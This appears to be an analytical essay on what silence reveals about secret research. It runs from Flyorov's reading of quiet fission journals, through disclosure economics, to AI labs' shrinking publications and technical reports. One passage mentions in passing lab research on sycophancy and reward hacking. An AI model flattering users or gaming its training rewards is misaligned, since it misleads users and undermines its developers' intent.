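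That is one official's memory after four decades, and most of the people who have told this story have had an institution to defend. *Атомная эра* is about the Academy's contribution and gives Flyorov and Ioffe some of the credit for the decision. *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (Visgin, 1992) reports that the intelligence files stayed sealed until 1992, when a retired intelligence officer brought copies to a Moscow history journal with an article on his service's role. For decades, people could therefore tell the story of the letter with few competing accounts from the intelligence side.

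The letter probably helped a little. Without espionage, Flyorov would have been a junior officer contradicting Khlopin and failing to persuade Ioffe. The government would have had the British report and the GRU's material even without him, and Kaftanov might well have gone to Ioffe anyway, perhaps later. But the spies' reports did not produce quick results on their own. Almost a year passed between the arrival of the British report and Stalin's order, so it probably mattered that a physicist was pressing the case from below.

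### What the missing papers could not show

Even if Flyorov had interpreted the silence perfectly, he would have learned very little about the American work, because a country's journals could go silent whether or not it was on course to build a bomb. German physicists had also stopped publishing on fission, yet their project began to stall in 1942, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, and by 1943 it was effectively no longer a contender.

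The gap didn't reveal a method either. Flyorov's sketch relied on uranium, and in his order of September 1942 Stalin likewise asked about a uranium bomb and assigned institutes to work on separating uranium's isotopes. The American plutonium route depended on results that Breit's committee and Szilard had kept out of print. In November 1940, Kurchatov had discussed carbon as a possible moderator if it absorbed few enough neutrons. Fermi and Anderson had already measured carbon's absorption, but Kurchatov could not look up their result. The censorship gave away that something was going on, but it still protected the details that would have saved a rival the most time.

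Flyorov also could not judge how far the work had progressed. The American journals had gone quiet by the autumn of 1940, when a handful of physicists were screening papers by mail, and were just as quiet in the summer of 1942, when the army was taking over. When Flyorov wrote to Stalin, nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's group achieved one in December 1942, and the journals did not report it.

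Kurchatov learned the scale of the American project from spies. In September 1944 he told Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, that he had spent a month studying 3,000 pages of new material, which showed a concentration of scientists and engineers unprecedented in the history of science. Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2 had about 100 people that year, including support staff. A 1945 Soviet intelligence summary, among the documents Visgin published, put the American stock of uranium-235 at 25 kilograms in April, growing by 7.5 kilograms a month. It described the plutonium bomb layer by layer and gave 10 July as the tentative date of the first test, which took place on 16 July.

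## When a lab's silence is evidence

A lab's silence on a subject is evidence of a secret only if a lab with no secret would probably have published something. Flyorov's inference from the American physics journals partly met this requirement. The same inference is harder to make about frontier AI labs, because they now keep quiet about most of their methods whether or not they have found anything.

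### Four conditions

Silence is most informative when researchers used to publish freely on a subject, stopped suddenly, kept publishing on other subjects, and had no good reason to stop other than secrecy. Each of these conditions makes silence less likely if the lab has no secret, so the silence is stronger evidence that it has one.

An open baseline is more useful the more often the group used to publish. If a group publishes r papers a year at random intervals and nothing changes, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−rt). The chance of six months without a paper is 5% for a group that used to publish six a year, but 61% for a group that published one a year, so the second group's silence is weak evidence. American physicists had a strong baseline in fission until 1940. Google had one in machine learning for most of the 2010s, as did OpenAI in its early years. Forecasters can't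 use either lab's baseline to interpret a quiet half-year in 2026, because the labs' publishing habits have changed since then.

Silence is better evidence of secrecy when it begins suddenly, because most innocent causes work slowly. Subjects go out of fashion over years, and teams move to other work a few people at a time. By contrast, Gregory Breit's committee took control of American fission papers within weeks. The AI labs became guarded over a much longer period, so an outsider can seldom tell in which month a lab stopped discussing a subject.

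The American silence also began with a single topic, although by 1942 wartime censorship and radar work were ordinary explanations for it. At an AI lab, the ordinary explanation is competition, which gives the lab a reason to withhold nearly everything that might help a rival train a better model. A gap in its papers therefore rarely points to one discovery.

Flyorov's evidence would have been stronger early in 1941, before the United States entered the war, because censorship was a less likely explanation for the silence then. But the Americans had no serious bomb programme at that time. Even a silence that meets all four conditions may mean only that somebody thinks the subject is dangerous.

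### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of holding an important unpublished method and, if it holds one, a 95% chance of staying silent on the subject. In an open field, a lab with no such method might still be silent 20% of the time because its researchers are busy with other things.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs like this one, 100 have a secret method, and 95 of those are silent. Of the other 900, 180 are silent. So 95 of the 275 silent labs have a secret method, and an outsider who notices this lab's silence should raise the probability that it has one from 10% to about 35%.

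Now suppose the field is closed, and labs without a secret are silent 85% of the time. There are then 95 silent labs with a secret and 765 without one, so the probability that a silent lab has a secret rises only to about 11%. Even if all 100 labs with a secret were silent, it would still be below 12%.

General secrecy therefore makes any particular silence uninformative. A lab can hide one discovery by staying quiet about everything, and a lab that has discovered nothing can hide that in the same way. In the closed field, an outsider learns more when a lab does publish on the subject, which is rare. Only 5 of the 140 labs that do so hold a secret method, so the probability that a publishing lab has one is under 4%, down from 10% before it published.

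### Why an honest seller should tell everything

Economists read silence more pessimistically, as a sign that people have bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague about the number, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". For the same reason, if he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, and he states the true number.

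Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the truth warrants. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't sometimes be too high. The salesman therefore never manages to hide anything that matters to the purchase.

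Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose their grades, employers will assume that a silent student has an average of about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45. The process repeats until only the weakest student has no reason to disclose.

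Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst one reported. This is a sensible rule for reading a launch announcement that lists eight benchmark scores.

Full disclosure depends on strong assumptions. Telling the truth must cost the seller nothing, and buyers must be able to check the seller's claims. Grossman's example of a claim they can't check is a doctor calling himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom pointed out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the more realistic case to others.

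### Why silence survives

Robert Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In the simplified version that Smith teaches, a firm learns its own value x and can reveal it at a fixed cost c, perhaps because rivals will make use of the information. The firm reveals any value above a threshold T, which satisfies

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The right-hand side is the average value of the firms that stay silent, so it is also the price investors will pay for a silent firm. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well whether it pays the cost of revealing its value or stays silent and is priced at the average.

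If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold is twice the cost. With a cost of 10, firms reveal every value above 20, and silence is bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect. With a cost of 40, firms reveal only values above 80, and a silent firm is worth 40 on average, not far below the overall average of 50. Once the cost reaches 50, no firm discloses and investors learn nothing from silence, as in the closed field of the worked example. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the paper, adds that the cost may fall over time, which would lower the threshold. A lab might likewise publish a method once its rivals have caught up.

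Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of his answers covers the case Milgrom had set aside, in which the manager has sometimes learned nothing and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one who has no news.

With the same even spread from 0 to 100 and half of all managers uninformed, Smith's version of the model gives a threshold of about 41. Informed managers reveal anything better than that and hide anything worse. About 29% of the silent managers are hiding a poor result, and the other 71% are uninformed. Investors can't tell which are which, so they price every silent firm at about 41. That overvalues the firms hiding poor results and, on average, undervalues the rest.

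A lab can easily hide bad findings by staying silent, because experiments often produce no clear result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has nothing to report.

### A secret, a failure or nothing

A frontier lab is much closer to Verrecchia's and Dye's firms than to the apple seller. Publishing a training method hurts the lab because rivals can copy it, and outsiders don't know which experiments the lab has run. So if a lab says nothing about, for example, a cheaper way to train models on long tasks, it may have found one and kept it secret, tried and failed to find one, or never tried.

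Verrecchia's fixed cost and Dye's uninformed managers can't explain why a lab would hide its best result, because in both models the firms with the best news always disclose it, unless the cost is so high that nobody does. Smith mentions that critics object to the assumption that the cost stays the same however good the news is. If better news provokes a more damaging response from a rival, a firm may prefer to reveal only its middling results, hiding the poor ones out of embarrassment and the best ones to avoid that response. Alfred Wagenhofer found such equilibria in 1990, and they are probably the closest fit to a lab with a valuable method. The silent labs then include those with the best results and those with the worst, so it is hard to rank labs by what they don't publish.

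Outsiders can learn a little more from a lab's silence if they separate capability from methods. According to Smith, a firm's incentive to disclose depends largely on whether its good news is also good news for its competitors. Competitors tend to scale back when a firm reveals technical progress they can't use, so the firm has good reason to announce it. Demonstrating a very strong model impresses investors and recruits without revealing how it was made, while explaining the methods helps rivals. Silence about capability should therefore be stronger evidence of bad news than silence about methods. It isn't conclusive, since a lab may also keep a strong model quiet to avoid alarming regulators, or because it never meant to sell it, as Anthropic said of Model 2.

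If a lab leaves out a released model's score on a standard benchmark, the model probably did badly, provided that every competitor reports a score, the test is cheap to run, and customers can rerun it. This inference is weaker for unreleased models, because customers can't test them.

### Anthropic's standing policy

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, and includes work on more efficient language models and better algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company wrote that it generally doesn't publish this work because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. The other two kinds are alignment capabilities, which concerns making models safer, and alignment science, which concerns finding out whether they are safe.

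An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of an Anthropic paper on a new reinforcement learning algorithm, because the company would have stayed silent whether or not it had found one. The silence also isn't a sign of embarrassing results, since a lab that follows this policy withholds good and bad results alike. In Verrecchia's terms, the lab behaves as if disclosure were very costly, although it is concerned about harm to the world as well as to the company.

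Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In March 2023 it wrote that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. This implies that Anthropic had held a model ahead of anything the public could use. But a lab with the same publication policy and a mediocre model would have published just as little in 2022.

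A gap in Anthropic's safety publications would be more meaningful than one in its capabilities publications, because the same document describes a steady stream of safety research and Anthropic does not publish its capabilities research as openly. If it suddenly stopped publishing on one safety technique while continuing with the rest, outsiders would have grounds to ask why. However, the two categories overlap. Anthropic notes that some safety methods are commercially valuable, and it could reclassify a promising one as capabilities research without telling anybody.

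### Silence about reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, best support Flyorov's way of thinking. In May 2023 OpenAI researchers published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of a mathematical solution. The company then worked on an important method for training models to reason, but published little on the subject until it released o1 in 2024, after months of press reports about a secret project called Q*.

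The silence alone was still weak evidence. OpenAI had by then stopped explaining how it trained its main models, so the lack of papers on reasoning hardly stood out. The press reports were stronger evidence because they named a project. Anthropic was also quiet about training models to reason, and it did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. In 2024, outsiders could not reliably have told from the missing papers alone which company was ahead.

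Hindsight is also a problem, because people remember this silence for the famous product that came out of it. A fair test would count every subject on which a lab went quiet in 2023 and 2024, including those the researchers had abandoned, but outsiders have no such list.

### Google DeepMind, ahead and then behind

A change in a lab's position is a fairer test of whether silence is evidence than a single success, because it shows whether the silence changed with the lab's fortunes. By the spring of 2025 Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research, so outsiders could expect to hear less from it whatever was happening inside. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes how Google's position then changed. Late in 2025 Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival, and OpenAI declared an internal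 emergency. By August 2026 Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

If DeepMind's publication rules were about as strict throughout, it was roughly as likely to stay silent when it was behind as when it was ahead. The likelihood ratio was then close to 1, so its silence was little evidence of a hidden lead. Inferring such a lead from its silence would have seemed right when Gemini 3 came out, but badly wrong by the following summer.

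A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that many of the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when the company failed to prioritize coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. If that is right, the decline had started months before Gemini 3 reached the top, and outsiders could not see it even in the released model's benchmark scores.

Nolan relied on three current employees and one former employee, all anonymous and some plainly unhappy. The index covers only models that Google had shipped. Google might have had a better model internally, and it claimed to have begun training Gemini 4. But a company spokesperson conceded that Google needed to improve at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own. The employees also described themselves as catching up, which is hard to reconcile with a large hidden lead.

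One informative silence in 2026 concerned a Google product release rather than a paper. In May, Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. The promise gave outsiders a date to check against and made it clear that Google had a model to release. Google missed that date and a second one in mid-July, while it continued to release smaller models. The delay alone didn't show that the model was weak, because a company can also miss a release date when a model is unsafe. Three engineers told Nolan that the cause was the neglect of coding.

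## How much labs publish, and which results

Outsiders could interpret a lab's silence much better if they knew how the lab chooses what to publish. Most research on the question counts papers, because papers are easy to count. But "publishes less" may mean that a lab puts out fewer papers, releases a smaller share of its results, or publishes papers that have less to do with its best models.

### Count, share and relevance

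The number of papers a lab publishes depends on how many results it has and what share of them it publishes. Suppose a lab publishes 60 of its 100 publishable results one year and 60 of 200 the next. The count stays the same, but the share falls from 60% to 30%. This could easily happen at a lab that has begun to use AI systems to speed up its own research. Neither the count nor the share measures relevance. The 60 papers might explain how the lab trained its best model, or they might all be about weather forecasting.

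Outsiders have measured only the number of papers labs publish, and not very well. The closest proxy for the share of its results that a lab publishes is its number of papers per researcher, if outsiders can estimate how many researchers it employs, but a low figure could mean either secrecy or slow research. To measure how relevant the published results are, they would have to know which methods went into the lab's best model. Citations are a poor substitute because other researchers can find a paper useful even if the lab no longer uses its method.

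### A count of start-ups' papers

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted the preprint *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. A unicorn is a private company worth more than $1 billion. Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, had criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for making claims with no published research behind them, and he wondered whether AI start-ups would show the same pattern.

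The team identified all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. They looked for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, which they took as a sign that the company had led the work. They found 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, according to Roughly Daily, a blog that reproduces a news report from the journal *Science*.

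According to Herald Business, 166 of the 317 companies had never led a paper. The 16 most prolific produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, followed by the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii with 26.6%. These companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1%.

Those 950 papers are nearly half of the 2,077 that the team found since 1998. If both figures were counted the same way, the start-ups' output was rising quickly in 2025. Some of the rise would come from an increase in the number of start-ups, but it doesn't look like a general retreat from publishing.

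The study provides little evidence about frontier labs. It excludes Google and Meta because they are not start-ups, so it has no data on Google DeepMind, which publishes far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the 317 companies don't train frontier models, and a company that builds products on someone else's model may have little research to publish, however open it is. The authorship rule also excludes any paper with a university student as first author and a professor as last, even if company researchers did much of the work.

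The team did not count blog posts or technical reports that never appeared as papers or preprints. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told *Science* that AI companies have embraced the "blogification" of research. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) collected 424 web articles and 180 machine-readable publications from OpenAI's first eleven calendar years, so web articles made up 70% of the total. Many were presumably announcements with no research, but some would have contained results that OpenAI published nowhere else.

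The study also cannot show what share of its results a company publishes. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and only eight of its researchers had five or more qualifying papers. Comparing those two numbers would exaggerate the company's secrecy, because the 4,500 include salespeople, lawyers and the engineers who keep ChatGPT running. The study acknowledges that it could not capture research that circulated only inside a company.

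### Counts for individual labs

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted generative AI papers from five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper by authorship, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of four authors work there.

| Company | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations per paper | Problems with the count |
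|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 | Combines DeepMind with the rest of Google |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | Omits work that appeared only on Microsoft's website |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | Omits work that appeared only on Meta's website |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | Includes research blog posts, but seems to lack a very highly cited paper |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | Includes research blog posts, and relies entirely on Anthropic's website |

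The database that supplied most of the papers contained nothing from Anthropic, so the team collected Anthropic's research from its website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for the other labs. OpenAI's report on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, still seems to be missing from the sample. The OpenAI papers in the sample have fewer than 18,000 citations in total, so omitting that report would make a big difference to any comparison by citations.

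Even with these problems, the gap between DeepMind and the other two labs is too large to be explained by how the papers were counted. But it doesn't show which lab is more open, because Google has many more researchers and has been publishing for longer.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have been withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that it had also gone from being a pure research lab to developing Google's Gemini models. An outsider can't tell from the falling number of papers alone whether DeepMind was publishing a smaller share of its work or had fewer results suited to papers because researchers had moved to product work.

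### What Google DeepMind holds back

People who have tried to get papers approved can reveal more about how labs choose which results to publish than we can learn by counting papers. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

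DeepMind blocked some papers outright, in addition to delaying others under embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the blocked papers included some with sensitive information about the Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

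DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This is plausible, since Strauss and colleagues credit Google and DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI alone, or about 185 a year. But the reply doesn't address the scientists' complaint about which papers the company held back.

DeepMind's publication rules discourage publishing both the best news and the worst, because a paper that reveals how Gemini works helps competitors and one in which Gemini does badly embarrasses Google. The resulting pattern resembles Wagenhofer's equilibria, in which firms withhold both extremes. A DeepMind paper in which Gemini beats its rivals is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the company were equally willing to publish a defeat.

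The first premise of the case against papers was that labs now publish a smaller or more selected part of their work. This story is direct but not overwhelming evidence of selection. It comes from seven people, some of whom had left the company and may have had grievances, and the many other outlets that carried it added no sources of their own. Nobody has shown that the published part is also smaller.

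DeepMind's mix of publications may have changed again in 2026. According to a Financial Times headline linked by Roughly Daily, the company dismantled the team behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. More than two million researchers had used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News, and the work won a Nobel Prize. DeepMind could also publish this research without helping OpenAI build a better chatbot. If the company does less research of this kind, its paper count may fall even without stricter publication rules.

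### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

The trend towards secrecy predates the report about DeepMind. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research. It attributed the change to the race to commercialise AI after the release of ChatGPT. More than two years later, Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, reported that Andy Konwinski, a founder of two AI companies, was urging academics to publish more openly because the leading companies had moved to publish less of their research. Both reports concern these companies as a group, and less is public about the internal rules at OpenAI and Meta than about DeepMind's.

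The subjects OpenAI writes about have changed somewhat. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the word "policy" was most prominent in its research publications between 2017 and 2019, and terms such as "alignment" and "responsible" became much more common after 2021. Strauss and colleagues say that OpenAI's early work studied how systems behaved once people were using them, and that the emphasis later moved towards existential risk and profitable applications. These changes may reflect a real shift in OpenAI's research interests, or only in what it was willing to discuss in public.

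Meta is harder to judge from its papers. Strauss and colleagues undercount them, and for several years Meta also let anyone download the parameters of its Llama models. Outsiders can learn a good deal from a downloaded model that a paper doesn't include, though they still can't recover the training method.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about what it withholds. Its policy limits the capabilities research it publishes, so its publications overrepresent safety research by design. Outsiders who know this can at least allow for it.

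### Why labs still publish

Frontier labs publish research even though it can reveal their methods to competitors, because publishing also benefits them. Each benefit favours a different kind of paper.

Labs originally published to recruit researchers. For about a decade, Semafor reports, technology companies attracted academics with large salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. Publishing also helps researchers get their next job, so a lab that forbids it has to offer them something else. Labs that publish to recruit favour elegant, general results that university researchers admire. They tend to leave out tedious work, such as cleaning data or keeping a large training run from crashing, even if it improved the model more. Loisel and colleagues found that 38% of the company-affiliated authors in their sample also held posts at universities or research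 institutes. Those authors are probably not typical of the people who build the companies' products.

Papers also build a lab's reputation, which gives labs a reason to publish successes rather than failures. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Papers seem to matter less to investors. Among the 317 start-ups, there was almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers. But many of those companies do no frontier research, so papers might still help a frontier lab raise money without the effect showing up in that figure.

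Some work is worth more to a lab if competitors use it too. For example, customers can compare models on a benchmark only if several companies report scores on it. The same is true of a safety test that a lab hopes regulators will adopt, or a format for connecting models to other software. Labs therefore have good reason to publish tests and connection formats, but this reason doesn't apply to training methods.

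Safety research can persuade regulators, customers and worried job applicants that a lab takes risks seriously, even when the results are unflattering. Strauss and colleagues mention Anthropic's work on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its makers wanted. These problems are easier to admit because other companies have them too.

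Labs have less to gain from studying harms they might be sued for. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright, and found them in only 4% of the companies' papers. The share for universities was only 6%, so the companies' fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. The difference is larger for some subjects. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8, although universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall.

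### Methods a lab no longer needs to protect

Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer is the standard cautionary example of publishing too freely. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times. A drug company can publish a discovery and rely on a patent to stop others from selling it. But AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing technical advances, Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told *Science*. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubts that anyone pays to use it.

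A simple model shows which methods a lab would still publish. Let B be what the lab gains from a paper, through recruitment or reputation. Let L be what it would lose if rivals learned a method they didn't have, and q the probability that they already have it. The lab should publish when

B > (1 − q) × L

If the possible loss is five times the gain, the lab should wait until it is more than 80% sure that its rivals already have the method. If the loss is only twice the gain, it needs to be more than 50% sure. If the loss is smaller than the gain, the lab can publish at once. The possible loss falls when the lab replaces the method with a better one, because competitors then learn only an outdated method.

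When a frontier lab publishes a training method, there is a good chance that rivals have already found it, that the lab has moved on to something better, or that the method never mattered much. Outsiders often can't tell which. The paper may still be correct and useful to other researchers, but it is a poor guide to what the lab is doing now.

The model also allows for labs that gain a lot by being open. Chinese companies in Loisel and colleagues' sample consistently published more than American ones, and one of them, Moonshot AI, released the parameters of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time. A company that wants developers around the world to adopt its models may gain more from openness than it loses, even when the method is new. Labs can also misjudge L. Google published the Transformer about five years before ChatGPT made its commercial value obvious.

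### Safety's share of the papers

People sometimes use publications to estimate how a lab divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Strauss and colleagues found that papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities', after adjusting for authorship. The 16% is a share of published papers, so it doesn't show how much of the companies' research effort goes to safety.

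An informal analysis used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. The share classified as safety had risen at OpenAI and fallen markedly at Anthropic, although many people regard Anthropic as the most safety-minded of the three.

Critics replied that the analysis had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, because the company puts them on a separate alignment site. They also noted that DeepMind does a lot of science unrelated to Gemini and can publish it freely, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work. A more careful count could fix both problems, but it couldn't answer their main objection, which was that labs publish very little of their work on improving frontier language models, so outsiders don't know how large the safety work is in comparison.

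Suppose a lab produces 100 results, 30 on safety and 70 on capabilities. It publishes 80% of its safety results and 10% of its capabilities results, or 24 safety papers and 7 capabilities papers. Safety is then 77% of what outsiders see. If the lab starts to publish 20% of its capabilities results, perhaps to advertise a coding product, safety falls to 63% of its publications, although nobody at the lab has changed projects. The apparent decline in Anthropic's share of safety papers could have the same cause, or the company could have shifted its effort. Outsiders can't tell which from the titles on its website.

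### Why conference papers became more open

AI research in general has become much more open over the past decade. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The proportion of empirical papers that shared code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%.

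They also estimated how many of the papers another team could reproduce, meaning that it could follow the documentation and reach the same conclusions. They did not rerun any experiments. Instead they borrowed success rates from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, who had tried to replicate 30 highly cited studies. That team had reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data (86%) and five of 15 with open data only (33%). In 2024, 64% of the conference papers had both and another 27% had open data only, so the estimate for that year is

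0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. Six successes in seven attempts is a very small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 97%, so the level of reproducibility is uncertain. The direction of change is much more certain, because it depends mainly on the growth in code and data sharing across tens of thousands of papers. However, the language model checked only whether a paper linked to code, not whether the link worked or the code was complete.

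This finding is compatible with the evidence of growing secrecy, because the two are about different groups of researchers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), for example, reports on a study that found AI companies withholding key information. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and frontier labs wrote only a small part of them, so the average would hardly change if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped publishing altogether.

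Selective publication can make a company's papers look more open. Suppose a company has 80 papers with code and 20 without. If it withholds the 20, the share of its published papers that come with code rises from 80% to 100%, but outsiders learn less. Something like this may have happened across the industry. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with at least one company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. From 2018 onwards, papers with company authors also tended to be better documented than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research or describe material that no longer gives the company a competitive edge.

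That explanation is plausible but unproven. The conferences grew so fast that companies could have written more papers each year and still made up a smaller share of the total. The industry group includes any paper with at least one company author, so many of its papers were written mostly at universities. Although the companies' papers are better documented, academic papers were more likely to share code at all five conferences in 2024.

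## What technical reports leave out

The second premise of the case against labs' publications is that they now contain less about how the labs make their models. Counting papers can't test this, but comparing technical reports can, because each report describes a particular model and readers can check which facts it includes. The clearest comparison is between two OpenAI documents published less than three years apart.

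### From GPT-3 to the models of 2025

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave enough detail for a well-funded competitor to attempt something similar. The model had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also listed the dimensions and training settings of GPT-3 and seven smaller models trained in the same way, the smallest with 125 million parameters. But OpenAI never properly identified two of the five data sources, both collections of books, and didn't release the model for download.

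OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives few details about how the company built the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a Transformer, to predict the next token using public and licensed data, then refined it with human feedback. The company disclosed nothing further about the model's size, hardware, compute, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. It planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

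*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies disclose about their flagship models. The last column of this table relies mainly on its findings for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

| Field | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Closed flagship models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion, plus the sizes of seven smaller models | Withheld | Withheld |
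| Data | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each source | "Publicly available" and licensed | Broad categories at most, no total size |
| Training compute | Total given | Shown only relative to GPT-4 itself | Withheld |
| Architecture | Layers, width and attention heads | A Transformer | General type at most |
| Training method | Objective, batch size, learning rate | Two stages, named | An outline at most |
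| Evaluation | Dozens of language benchmarks | Professional exams and benchmarks | Many benchmarks, and often safety tests |

Evaluation is the only area in which readers have gained much information, but they now learn less about the overlap between test questions and training data. OpenAI checked how many of GPT-4's test questions were in its training data, found that parts of one benchmark had been included by accident, and left that benchmark out of its results. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored in 2025 adequately disclosed this overlap, so readers can't easily tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

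Stanford HAI noted that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with the model card and report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments.

### What a missing number costs

With two numbers from the GPT-3 paper, anyone can estimate how much computing power went into the model. For each token in the training data, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

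compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

(FLOP means floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training.) The paper reports almost the same total, so the rule works well for this model.

The GPT-4 report contains neither input. It does include a chart of performance against compute, but OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and expressed everything else as a fraction of it. The company had fitted a curve to much smaller models,

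L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Readers therefore learned that OpenAI could forecast the result of a very expensive training run before paying for it, which was valuable know-how in 2023. But the chart would look the same if GPT-4 had taken 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁶.

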